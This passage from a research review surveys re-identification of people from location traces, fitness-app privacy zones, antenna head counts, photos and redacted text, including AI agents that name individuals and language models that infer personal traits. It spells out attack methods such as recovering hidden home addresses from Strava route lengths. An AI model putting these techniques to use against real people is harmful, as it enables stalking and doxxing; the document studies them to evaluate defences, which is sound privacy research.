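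A similar argument took place in the journal *Science* over a study by de Montjoye and other colleagues, which covered three months of card payments by 1.1 million people and found that four purchases singled out 90% of them. In 2016 David Sánchez, Sergio Martínez and Josep Domingo-Ferrer responded that well-established techniques could anonymise such data, and demonstrated them on an artificial dataset. De Montjoye and Alex Pentland answered that the artificial data looked nothing like real records with many details per person, and that the techniques fail on such records. For location data, the results on coarsening support de Montjoye and Pentland, since the traces stayed identifiable until blurring had removed most of their usefulness.

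*Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) re-identified individuals in a supposedly anonymous release of public transport card records, using only a little public information.

### AI agents that find the name

In 2026 AI agents made it much easier to find the name behind a location trace. For *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland who agreed to let them try to identify them. For ethical reasons, they simulated three weeks of GPS readings for each person instead of using real traces. The readings were based on the person's true home and workplace, with invented leisure stops and realistic errors. They gave each trace to a group of agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with access to the web but not to the volunteers' details.

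The agents first found where the phone was at night and during the working day. They converted these coordinates into addresses and looked up the home in the Swiss register of buildings to see whether it was a house or a block of flats. If the home looked promising, they searched directories, company websites and social media for somebody who lived at one address and worked at the other. They stopped whenever the evidence was too weak.

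The agents correctly named 18 of the 43 volunteers and misidentified one. Thees and colleagues had searched the web by hand and judged that public information was enough to identify 25 of the volunteers, so the agents named 72% of those judged identifiable. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. In 2007, the researcher John Krumm tried something similar with the GPS traces of 172 drivers and an online phone directory, and named about 5% of them.

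This changes the argument about four points, because the agents had no prior knowledge of any volunteer. They got the two most useful places from the trace itself and the names from the web. The volunteers they did not identify were protected mostly by a lack of public information about them or by living in a building with many other households. People in the public residential register were easier to find.

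Forty-three volunteers are too few to estimate a rate for any country. Switzerland's detailed building register also made identification easier. Thees and colleagues ran each case only once and had no human investigators for comparison. Real traces could be harder to identify because GPS readings are often noisier, or easier because they show which clubs and restaurants a person goes to. But $2.24 is so little that the attack could be worthwhile even with a much lower success rate.

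### From location records to training data

The arithmetic is the part of this research that applies most directly to scrubbing. A clue worth 5 bits seems harmless, because among 1.5 million people it still fits about 47,000. Four or five such clues can leave one person. A tool that checks a document one detail at a time could therefore approve every detail and still let through a text that fits only one person. For example, a forum post with the author's name removed may still mention a profession, an unusual illness, a child's age and a town.

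Coarsening works well when a record contains only a few details. In Cavoukian and Castro's example, replacing a full date of birth with the month and year cut the share of uniquely identifiable people from 63% to 4.2%. Narayanan and Felten answered that such records have become rare. The average customer in a set of film ratings released by Netflix had 213 ratings, each with a date. Years of a person's posts or emails contain far more details, and a developer would have to blur many of them.

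Other parts of the research don't apply to trained models. An attacker who knows a few true points about someone can use them to find the rest of that person's trace in a dataset, because the whole trace is there. A trained model contains no such record, so the same few points may retrieve nothing else about the person. A dataset search also shows the attacker whether one trace matches, or none, or several, whereas a model may give a confident answer in all three cases.

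Counting bits also assumes a list of candidates to narrow down. Such a list exists for who wrote a post or which city somebody lives in, but not for most general facts. For example, people don't work out how to synthesise a toxin by eliminating recipes from a list. Missing information also matters less when identifying someone from their locations. An attacker who doesn't know where you were on Tuesday can use Wednesday instead, since almost any four points are enough, whereas a deduction may fail if a single premise is missing.

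## Recovering hidden places and traits from signals left in

An attacker has to know something about a person already to pick out that person's trace from many others. Sometimes an attacker needs no such knowledge, because the publisher hid the sensitive detail but left in data from which anyone can calculate it.

Users of Strava, an app for recording runs and bike rides, often share their routes publicly, and a route that starts at the front door reveals the user's address. Strava therefore lets users set up a privacy zone around an address, which hides the part of the route inside it. But the app still published the length of the whole route, including the hidden part. In *A Run a Day Won't Keep the Hacker Away*, Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) used those lengths to find the hidden address in up to 85% of zones.

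### Working out where a run began

The first privacy zones were circles centred on the protected address. Every route stopped at the edge of the circle, so anyone who drew a circle through those points would find the address at its centre. Hassan, Hussain and Bates (2018), in *Analysis of Privacy Protections in Fitness Tracking Social Networks*, automated this method and found the protected addresses of 84% of about 432,000 users with zones. Several apps responded by moving the centre of the circle a random distance away from the address.

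The method that Dhondt and colleagues developed doesn't need the centre. Imagine a town whose streets run only north–south and east–west, close together. On one run, the first visible point is A, and the app shows that the runner had already covered 200 m by then. On another run the first visible point is B, which is 300 m east of A on the same street, and the hidden part is 220 m long. If home is $x$ metres east of A and $y$ metres off the street, and the runner took the shortest way each time, then

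$$x + y = 200, \qquad (300 - x) + y = 220.$$

Adding the equations gives $300 + 2y = 420$, so $y = 60$ and $x = 140$. Home is therefore 60 m north or south of a known spot on the street. A third run can distinguish the two. If it emerges 200 m due north of that spot, its hidden part will be 140 m long for the northern address and 260 m for the southern one.

Real streets are less regular, GPS readings contain errors and runners take detours. Dhondt and colleagues therefore took a street map and placed a candidate address every 3 m along the roads inside the zone. For each candidate $v$, they compared the published hidden distance $o_i$ of every run with the shortest distance by road, $d(g_i, v)$, from the point $g_i$ where that run emerged. They chose the candidate with the smallest total mismatch:

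$$\hat v = \arg\min_v \sum_i |o_i - d(g_i, v)|.$$

To test this, they collected 1.4 million activities by 4,000 Strava users and found 4,689 places where people regularly started or finished without a zone. They drew artificial zones around these places and tried to recover the hidden locations. They succeeded for 85% of zones with a radius of 200 m, 55% at 1 km, and about 40% at 1.6 km, the largest size Strava offered. Some apps publish only a run's total length, which doesn't show how the hidden distance is split between the start and the finish. This hardly improved privacy, because enough runs had only one hidden end.

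The researchers defined success fairly generously. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times on random resamples of each person's runs, and counted a success if the true address was within 23 m of any resulting guess. The smallest zones typically produced ten different guesses, but these were usually close together, with a typical error of about 16 m, so a stalker might have to choose among a few houses.

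Strava responded that there had been no leaks or cyber attacks, according to Cycling Weekly's *Hackers can find your home on Strava*. The method requires neither, because it uses only what the app shows ordinary users.

Dating apps that show how far away other users are have the same problem. An attacker can check the distance to one person from several positions, draw a circle around each position with that distance as the radius, and see where the circles cross. In *The Illusion of Privacy*, Bukhteyev (2024) located users of the dating app Hornet to within 10 m, even when they had hidden their distance. Le Pochat, who had worked on the Strava study, told Dark Reading for its article *Swipe Right for Data Leaks* that six dating apps, including Bumble and Hinge, allowed somebody to pinpoint a user by working out how the app calculated distances.

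### Why random noise averages out

An app could add a random error to each published distance. Dhondt and colleagues tested this defence on zones with a radius of 400 m. Their attack worked 77% of the time without any defence and 78% of the time with errors of up to 100 m.

To see why, suppose that the hidden part of a run is really 180 m long, and that the app adds a new random error between −100 m and +100 m each time. The standard deviation of one such error is $100/\sqrt{3} \approx 58$ m. If the runner takes the same route $n$ times, an attacker can average the published distances, and the standard deviation of the average is

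$$\frac{58}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ m}.$$

This is about 12 m after 25 runs and about 6 m after 100. The typical user in the Strava data had 136 public activities. People go home far more often than anywhere else, so this kind of noise gives the least protection to the place they most want to hide. Formal schemes for adding noise to locations have to account for this repetition.

If the app instead rounds to the nearest 200 m, it publishes 180 m as 200 m every time, so the attacker learns no more from a hundred runs than from one. This rounding never changes a distance by more than 100 m, the same limit as the noise, yet it cut the success rate to 43%. Rounding to the nearest 500 m cut it to 8.6%.

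The noise did make the attacker less certain. It raised the typical error of the guesses from 27 m to 41 m and more than doubled the number of different guesses. An app might instead pick one random error for each address and keep it. That error would not average out, but an attacker with enough different routes could treat it as one more unknown and solve for it. Dhondt and colleagues warn that some other apparent remedies could backfire. For example, giving a zone a new random centre makes later runs emerge at new points, which gives the attacker more equations.

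### Paths recovered from head counts

A phone company can publish the number of phones connected to each antenna in each half-hour instead of individual traces, so that no record of any person remains. In *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) still rebuilt individual paths from such counts. They computed the counts from the real traces of 100,000 customers of a Chinese phone network and 15,500 users of a mobile app, then checked the rebuilt paths against the originals.

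The counts show how many people are at each place at each moment, but not who moved where. Xu and colleagues filled this in with three assumptions about how people behave. At night most people stay put, so the method links each person to a nearby position in the next half-hour, choosing the links that make the total distance as small as possible. During the day people tend to keep going the way they were going. If $q_t$ is someone's position now and $q_{t-1}$ was their position half an hour ago, the method predicts

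$$\hat q_{t+1} = q_t + (q_t - q_{t-1}),$$

and again chooses the links that put everyone as close as possible to their predicted positions.

The third assumption is that people repeat themselves from day to day, which allows the method to join Monday's paths to Tuesday's. It measures how different two days are using entropy, $H$, which is higher when somebody spreads their time over more places:

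$$G = H(\text{both days}) - \frac{H(\text{Monday}) + H(\text{Tuesday})}{2}.$$

Suppose a Monday path is split equally between two antennas, so its entropy is 1 bit. If a Tuesday path is split equally between the same two antennas, the combined path's entropy is also 1 bit and $G = 0$, so the paths probably belong to the same person. If the Tuesday path is split equally between two other antennas, the combined path is spread evenly over four, so its entropy is 2 bits and $G = 1$.

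The rebuilt paths showed the correct antenna for 91% of half-hours among the app users and 73% among the phone customers. In more than 95% of cases, the two most visited places were enough to tell a rebuilt path from all the others, and an attacker could use them to look for the person's name.

The app users spent 76% of their time at a single antenna, so a method that placed each of them there all day would score 76%. Accuracy also fell with more people, from 99% for random samples of 1,000 phone customers to about 50% for samples of 100,000, which is hard to reconcile with the 73% reported for the same dataset.

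D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rebuilt the method because the original data and code were not public. On small groups of people in Beijing, the original method got at most 41% of points right, and an improved version got 54%. For taxis in Porto, the best result was 32%. They concluded that the leak is real but that the first study probably overstated it, since its data suited the method unusually well. Their own data was a poor fit because, to get enough people into the same week, they had to shift trips in time and fill gaps with each person's last known position, which would have disturbed the daily habits that the method relies on. Both studies also used counts that included the same people at every step, whereas real counts would often miss somebody whose phone was off.

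### Routes from a phone's power use

Phone owners can stop an app from using GPS, but in *PowerSpy* (2015), researchers inferred routes from a phone's power consumption alone. A phone's radio generally uses more power where the signal is weak, so driving along a particular road produces a characteristic pattern of power use. The researchers tested three uses of this pattern on data from popular phones: recognising which of several known routes a phone took, following it along a route in real time, and piecing together a new route. Recognising a known route is the easiest, because the attacker only has to choose from a list. The researchers argued that apps should need permission even for sensors that seem harmless.

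Elevation can also reveal a location. Dhondt and colleagues cite earlier work by Meteriz and colleagues, who identified the city or borough of a workout from its climbs and descents alone, if they already had a list of places the person might have visited.

### Photographs without a location tag

Phones usually store a photo's coordinates in the image file. These are easy to delete, but the picture still shows the street. Finding a place from a picture used to take a skilled person or a system trained to match images to places, such as *PIGEON* (2023). General-purpose models can now do it for anyone who uploads a photo. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo et al., 2025) found that models that reason step by step could accurately locate casual photos taken in California.

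In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 525 outdoor photos from around the world. They excluded photos with famous landmarks or visible information that directly gave the location. They asked each model to list clues in each photo, such as road markings, plants and building styles, and to use them with web search to narrow the location from country to street. Google's Gemini-3-Flash placed 26% of the photos within 1 km of the true spot and 58% within 25 km, compared with 17% and 48% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Processing each photo cost less than 20 cents. Neither model was its maker's strongest, so stronger models would probably do better.

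The method mattered too. When Shi and colleagues simply asked GPT-5-mini where a photo was taken, it placed only 8% within 1 km.

Plants, climate and terrain mostly helped the model find the right region. It usually needed small details to find the street, and it cited signs in 69% of the photos it placed within 1 km and small street fixtures in 66%. In one example, it recognised a shopping district in Austin, Texas, from its combination of shops. No single shop would have been enough, since each has branches elsewhere.

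All but 46 of the photos came from existing research datasets, most of which had been public for years. Some of these photos may have been in the models' training data, perhaps with their coordinates, in which case part of the result is memorisation rather than inference.

### Race in X-rays

Someone who deletes a street sign from a photo knows what they are removing, but nobody can identify the signal of race that Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found in X-rays in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray. The researchers trained standard image-recognition models on chest X-rays labelled with patients' self-reported race, then gave them new X-rays without the labels.

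They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient from a group than to a random patient from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.91 and 0.99, even on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data.

The researchers tested whether other differences between patients could explain the models' accuracy. Body-mass index, a measure of build, gave an AUC of only 0.55 on its own. The patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave 0.65. The researchers also clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, since bones are the brightest part of an X-ray, and the models still scored about 0.95.

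The researchers then damaged the images. One filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine texture, until the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that they were looking at an X-ray. The models still performed well. In most cases, they did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. Even at 4 by 4 pixels, they did better than chance. Adding noise did lower the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. But the researchers could not find any region, level of detail or physical trait that carried the signal.

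Results from other medical data are mixed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less well, and worse still at other hospitals. The models seemed to rely on other traits whose frequency differs between racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues had tested several such traits and found them too weak to explain their own results, though they allow that a combination of these and others might explain part of the effect. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

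People can't remove a signal from data if they can't see it. A hospital that wants a diagnostic model to take no account of race might delete race from the patient records, but Gichoya and colleagues think that removing it from the images as well may be impossible. They instead recommend that datasets include patients' reported race where possible, so that people can check whether a model treats groups differently. Deleting the label also removes the easiest way to find out whether the signal is still there.

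The models in their experiment learned from tens of thousands of patients whose race was on record, an advantage that many attackers lack. Without those labels, nobody could have trained the models to find the signal. A model trained to diagnose pneumonia could pick up the same signal, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

### Closing a leak by changing the linked field

Defenders of scrubbing can reply that many of these leaks have a known cause, and that changing the linked field too can close them. The fitness app Relive removes the hidden part of a run completely, including its length, and Dhondt and colleagues could not attack it. Rounding distances to the nearest kilometre reduced the attack's success rate to 3%.

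These protections make the app less useful to people who use it properly, many of whom share their runs to compare small improvements with friends. If the app rounded distances to the nearest 500 m, a run of 4.8 km at 5 minutes per kilometre would appear as 5 km at 4 minutes 48 seconds per kilometre. Cutting out the hidden part makes every run look shorter than it was. Larger zones can hide a short run entirely, which may be why about two thirds of the users with zones chose a radius of 400 m or less.

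Hornet's developers also changed how precisely their app revealed distances. According to Check Point's *Not So Private After All*, this reduced the accuracy of the attack from 10 m to 50 m. An error of 50 m may hide which flat a city resident lives in, but it may still be small enough to identify a house in the countryside.

Xu and colleagues also merged the antennas in the head counts into districts of about a hundred each. The accuracy of the rebuilt paths rose from 73% to 89%, because a district is easier to guess than an antenna. But the two most visited places singled out only 62% of the paths, down from 95%, and a path between districts reveals less about anybody. Planners could no longer tell from the merged counts how many people use a particular station.

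Deleting location clues from photographs helped only a little. When Shi and colleagues painted over the clues, GPT-5-mini still placed 11% of the photos within 1 km, compared with 17% before, and its accuracy at 25 km barely changed. Planting false clues worked much better, cutting the share within 1 km to 2.5%. Their tool picks a distant place with similar scenery and alters about three details to suit it, such as a road sign. Attackers who told the model to discard clues that conflicted with the rest did somewhat better, but still rarely found the street. The altered photos looked very similar to the originals by the researchers' measures, so the main drawback is that they may show friends false details as well.

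## What language models infer from redacted text

A running app publishes only a few fields, so its developers can round or delete the ones that reveal an address, but any word in ordinary writing can be a clue. Staab and colleagues began research on this problem in 2023 with the study that includes the hook-turn comment, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They tested how much language models could tell about Reddit users from their real comments, before and after a commercial tool masked the text.

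### Traits from Reddit comments

The researchers sampled 520 Reddit users, who had written 5,814 comments between 2012 and early 2016 in forums where people tend to mention personal details. They looked for eight traits: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, place of birth and current location.

Two people from the research team read every profile and wrote down whatever traits they could work out, rather than asking the users for the right answers. They rated each trait from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty. Unlike the models, they could see which forum a comment came from, such as one for residents of Houston, and could search the web in the hardest cases. The researchers kept the 1,066 labels the readers were at least "quite certain" of. About a quarter of the data was labelled twice, and the two readers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels at this level of certainty.

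GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85% of the time, and at least one of its first three guesses matched 95% of the time. It did best on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%), and worst on income (63%). It got 86% of locations right, and 78% of ages, usually to within five years. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 matched 51% of all labels and the largest matched 66%.

These figures measure agreement with careful human readers, so a wrong guess could count as correct if the readers and the model shared a stereotype. The labels also cover only about a quarter of the 520 people's 4,160 traits. For the rest, the readers either found nothing or were unsure, so the 85% is not the chance that GPT-4 can work out a random user's income. *GraphProfiler* (2026) tests models against a better source of truth, the age and sex that Reddit users had put in their own profile tags, and filters out comments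 that directly disclose the answer.

The two readers needed about 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. Anyone can now profile thousands of people this way, whereas before it took a skilled investigator to profile a few.

The comments were public, so the models might have seen them in training. To check whether the models had memorised them, the researchers gave several models the first part of each of 720 long comments and asked for the next 50 tokens. The models reproduced a few jokes, web addresses and other stock passages, but almost nothing personal to the commenters. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

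### The hook turn, clue by clue

In the hook-turn comment, the term "hook turn" is by far the strongest clue to where the writer lives. "Intersection" is weak evidence against Britain, where most people would say "junction". "My commute" means that the writer makes the journey regularly, which rules out most visitors. "Always get stuck" suggests heavy traffic, but that fits any large city.

Bayes' rule shows how one phrase can outweigh everything else:

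$$\frac{P(\text{Melbourne} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{elsewhere} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{Melbourne})}{P(\text{elsewhere})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{Melbourne})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{elsewhere})}.$$

Suppose that one in 200 people who complain about their commute on Reddit lives in Melbourne, and that people there are 1,000 times as likely as the others to mention a hook turn. (Both numbers are invented.) If a complaint mentions a hook turn, the probability that the writer lives in Melbourne rises from 0.5% to about 83%. Without the phrase, the best guess would be a much larger city.

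A masking tool would find nothing to remove from this comment. To hide the city, someone would have to know what a hook turn is and replace the term with something like "waiting to turn".

### What a masking tool leaves behind

Staab and colleagues ran every comment through the Azure tool and gave GPT-4 the result. GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from 86%, although the tool had removed every place name it could detect.

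The masking helped more when the author had revealed the trait openly. For the easiest labels, where authors more or less stated the answer, accuracy fell from 85% to 44%. For labels that required some reasoning (level 3), it fell only from 78% to 64%. In one of the harder examples, someone in Switzerland mentions having had to do "RS" before university. RS is recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, so the writer is probably male, but a tool that searches for personal details would not flag the abbreviation.

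At the hardest level, accuracy fell from 69% to 62%. This is weak evidence that masking fails against difficult inferences, because the group had only 13 labels and the difference is one answer. The results for the middle levels are more reliable. Masking worked better at level 4, where accuracy fell from 84% to 53%. Those cases often depended on a fact that a person would look up, such as where a local event takes place, and the tool could mask the event's name.

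### Inference and base rates

A model can be right about someone without learning anything from what they wrote. If 70% of the people in a dataset are men, a program that always answers "male" will be right 70% of the time but wrong about every woman. The privacy risk from the text depends on how much it improves accuracy over that base rate.

Random guessing rarely produces the right city when there is no list to choose from, but it gets a person's sex right about half the time, and sex accounts for over a quarter of the Reddit labels. One way to control for this is to use a balanced dataset. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of 100 tweets from each of 1,900 people, drawn from a collection with equal numbers of men and women, and it identified their sex correctly 90% of the time. The best system in an earlier competition, which its developers had trained specially for the task, got 82%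 on a different sample from the same source.

Another control is to compare the model with a program that always gives the most common answer, or the median for numerical traits. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attack on the running summary that some language models keep of what they have read. The attacker sees part of this summary but none of the text. The attack's guesses of writers' ages were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median. They were within five years for 48% of writers, compared with 24% for the median. The attack therefore recovered some information about age, though often not enough for a precise estimate.

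There is no sharp line between inferring a trait and guessing it from a base rate. A guess based on a mention of hook turns relies on a statistic about people who mention them, just as guessing "male" relies on a statistic about Reddit users. But the first group is small, and the author's own words put them in it. In a test with American census records, GPT-4 predicted traits such as income or place of birth from a few other facts, and was clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The test involved no text, so the model must have learned which traits tend to go together.

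### SynthPAI and newer models

The researchers did not publish the Reddit profiles because they contain real people's secrets. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) built a substitute called SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*. They had GPT-4 invent 300 people, then told language models to play those people in 103 discussion threads without stating their traits. A person checked all 7,823 comments and the traits that could be inferred from them. Forty volunteers who tried to tell the comments from real ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

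Researchers know the true personal details in SynthPAI because they assigned them. GPT-4 scored highest of 18 models, at 76%. On average, the models scored about 10 points lower than on the real comments, partly because real people sometimes state their age, city and income in a single post. GPT-4 could again infer about half of the locations after the Azure tool masked the text. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) explains that the clues in SynthPAI are spread through topics, style and context, so there is no particular phrase to remove.

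Newer models have not done better on this test. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One likely reason is that GPT-4 had an advantage, because it generated the fictional people and proposed most of the labels. Another is that short comments contain limited information, so better reasoning won't help once a model has used every clue. Much stronger models are available in late 2026, but this limit may keep them from scoring much higher on SynthPAI.

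Real people's posting histories give a model more text to draw inferences from than synthetic ones do. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that SynthPAI's imaginary users post less often than real Reddit users and write much shorter posts. The paper also describes a system in which four language-model agents divide the work of profiling someone. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give that system's accuracy as 85% to 92%.

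Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking suggest that accuracy still varies a lot between traits. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), the model's inferences about users received high scores 90% of the time for the languages they used, 80% for their interests, 67% for where they lived, and 45% for the make-up of their family. These percentages appear to come from small samples (the exact figure for family is 45.45%, which equals 5 out of 11), so the order of the traits is more informative than the figures.

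### From traits to a name

Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could work out details such as an author's city, job and age, then use them to identify the author. To check the answers, they chose users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own profiles on LinkedIn, where people list their jobs under their real names. They had a model remove names, links and usernames, but left in employers, interests and other details that many people share.

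Precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are right, and recall is the share of findable people the attacker identifies. An attacker who answers only when very sure has high precision and low recall. An AI agent with web access correctly named 226 of 338 people, a recall of 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave up on the others, so its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, about the same as in the attack on Swiss location traces.

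Web searches are hard to study systematically, so the researchers also ran tests with a fixed list of candidates. In the largest test, they tried to match 987 people on LinkedIn to their Hacker News accounts, from a list of about 89,000. At 99% precision, they found 45% of the accounts, while an older statistical method, first used to re-identify people in the Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

Being hidden among more candidates protected people less than one might expect. At 90% precision, recall was 68% with 1,000 candidates and 55% with 89,000. An attacker needs only about 6.5 more bits of information to identify someone in a crowd 89 times larger, and years of comments contain far more than that. Extending this trend, the researchers project a recall of about 45% with a million candidates.

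People who wrote less were much harder to identify. In another test, the researchers split 9,781 Reddit users' film discussions into two profiles each and tried to match the profiles using only the films mentioned. At 90% precision, they could match 8.5% of users. They matched 3% of those who had mentioned just one film in both profiles, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Each film helps identify a user in the same way that a known place and time does in a location trace.

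Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide their identity, so recall is probably lower for people who are. The models may also have seen some of the comments in training. Memory cannot explain all of the recall, though, because letting the model reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36% to 45%.

### When most people have no match

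In most of these tests, everyone the attacker looked for was on the list. A real attacker will often look for people who aren't there, and may name someone anyway. Let $\pi$ be the share of people who have a match, $T$ the recall, $F$ the share of matchable people for whom the attacker picks the wrong candidate, and $U$ the share of unmatchable people for whom the attacker names anybody at all. Then

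$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi F + (1-\pi)U}.$$

A hypothetical attacker with $T = 0.40$ and $F = U = 0.04$ is right about 91% of the names it gives if everyone has a match, 50% if one person in ten does, and 9% if one in a hundred does. The same problem arises in the location studies, where a unique match may still be a stranger's trace.

The attacker can compensate by answering only in the clearest cases. Lermen and colleagues report that a version of their attack would still find at least 9% of matchable users at 90% precision, even if only one user in 10,000 had a match. Their test is too small to support that. With matches that rare, 90% precision allows only about one false match per million unmatchable users, and they tested 5,000. The attack can't have made any false matches among those 5,000 at that setting, but an attack with an error rate of one in 2,000 could also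 have made none. At that error rate, with matches that rare, about 98% of the names would be wrong. The finding that some people remain identifiable when matches are fairly common is better supported.

### Interviews, patients and court cases

The Hacker News users were only artificially anonymous, but researchers have also tried to identify people from interviews that a company had redacted before publication. In 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, 125 of them with scientists, in which an AI interviewer asked people how they use AI at work. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that 24 of the scientists had mentioned a publication, and that AI agents identified the work of 6 of them. Sometimes no single answer was enough to identify a scientist, but the interviewer's follow-up questions had drawn out further details that were enough in combination.

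Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the 125 scientists and believe they succeeded with 9, or 7% of the full group. Their agent also named two people whose careers did not fit the transcripts. Nobody has the true list of participants, so in both studies a person judged whether the match was convincing.

Two later studies covered all 1,250 interviews. *AgentDoxx* (2026) found a high-confidence candidate for 124 of them (10%) in a first pass. Repeated searches on the same transcript can lead to different people, so the researchers then checked their candidates over several rounds. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) kept only cases with verifiable evidence and found 53, about 4%. Some of those point to a small group, such as one paper's coauthors. The redaction seems to have protected most participants, though not necessarily those who described work they had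 published.

With medical records, the first difficulty is finding everything the rules say to delete. American health privacy rules list identifiers, such as names, that hospitals can remove before sharing notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test on nursing notes in which dictionary-based tools found 97% of the names, while a neural network trained on other notes found 39%. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports that a model prompted with one institution's habits found patient identifiers that both de-identification tools and the answer keys used to grade them had missed.

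Even a perfect redaction tool would leave clues in the rest of the text. According to Lermen and colleagues, earlier work by Xin and colleagues found that commercial masking of medical records and chatbot conversations left enough meaning for an attacker with outside information to infer sensitive traits. Results for court decisions are more reassuring. Nyffenegger and colleagues found that models could often re-identify people from redacted Wikipedia pages, but even the best models struggled with real anonymised judgments. Far more has been written about people with Wikipedia pages than about most people in court cases.

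### Rewriting until the guesses fail

People are bad at judging which of an author's traits can be inferred from a text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to do this for short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance. Language models are much better at it, so they can also help authors hide these traits. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) developed a defence based on this idea in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*.

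Their method uses two models. One reads the text and guesses the author's traits, explaining which words it relied on. The other receives the text and those guesses, and rewrites the revealing parts. The first model then reads the new version, and so on:

$$t_{i+1} = M_{\text{rewrite}}\big(t_i,\; M_{\text{guess}}(t_i)\big),$$

where $t_i$ is the text after $i$ rounds. The loop stops when the guesser can no longer infer the traits, or after a fixed number of rounds.

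One of the researchers' examples shows why repeated rounds of guessing and rewriting help. A commenter writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are now 25. In the first round, the guesser finds the stated age, and the rewriter might delete "now I am 25". But the iPhone came out in 2007, so if the comment dates from 2023, the guesser can add 16 to 9 and still get 25. In the next round, the rewriter might say instead that the commenter was a child when smartphones appeared, which leaves only a rough age range. After the first round, a conventional test would count one of two revealing phrases as removed and give the tool a score of 50%, although the guesser could still work out the exact age.

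The researchers tested the loop on 426 of the shorter Reddit profiles, using GPT-4 to infer traits from the final text. It inferred 87% of the traits from the original comments and 66% after the Azure tool masked them. When GPT-4 also did the guessing and rewriting in the loop, it inferred 45% after three rounds and 42% after five. When GPT-4 rewrote the text without seeing any guesses, five rounds gave less protection than two rounds of the full loop.

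The loop was best at removing precise information. After masking, GPT-4 could still name 25% of the cities. One round of rewriting cut this to 7%, and three rounds to 1%. The loop was much less effective when the readers had known only an author's country. GPT-4 could still name 46% of those countries after three rounds.

Rewriting a text changes its meaning, but less than replacing words with asterisks does. In a study with 50 participants, rewritten texts scored 0.73 out of 1 for keeping the original meaning, compared with 0.47 for texts full of asterisks. They were also far more readable (0.89 against 0.38). But the score for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round of rewriting to 0.67 after three. Five people rated each text. After one round, every text was usable in an online discussion according to most of its raters, but after three rounds only 88% were. Some posts can't serve their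 purpose without the detail that rewriting would remove. For example, someone who wants advice about a junction in Melbourne has to mention the city.

The 42% that remained after five rounds includes some guesses from base rates. In one example, the loop had removed every mention of the author's sex from a comment about shades of lipstick, but GPT-4 still correctly guessed "female" from the topic. The researchers also asked GPT-4 whether each correct answer rested on direct evidence or only on what was statistically likely. It chose direct evidence less often after rewriting than after masking.

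Yan and colleagues report results by trait for a refined version of the loop, which also gives the rewriter the words that most influenced the guess. A small Llama model correctly inferred 74% of locations and 84% of birthplaces from the original text, but only 7% and 15% after rewriting. Its accuracy for sex fell from 79% to 53%, which is close to chance. Accuracy for income fell only from 51% to 41%, but this is hard to interpret because income has few categories and one may be much more common than the others.

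### Whether the rewriting holds against a stronger reader

A loop of guessing and rewriting can only remove the clues that the guessing model detects, so Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4's rewritten texts on other models. Claude 3 Opus and a large Llama model inferred about as much as GPT-4 did through the first four rounds. After the fifth, GPT-4's own score understated how much could be inferred by about 4 points. Those models were roughly as capable as GPT-4, so this mostly tested the texts against different models, not stronger ones.

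Yan and colleagues provide a better test because they also ran the original loop with the much weaker GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of traits that three models inferred from SynthPAI comments.

| Text | Read by GPT-3.5 | Read by GPT-4o | Read by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 57 | 71 | 68 |
| Rewritten with GPT-3.5 | 40 | 46 | 48 |
| Rewritten with GPT-4o | 37 | 42 | 44 |

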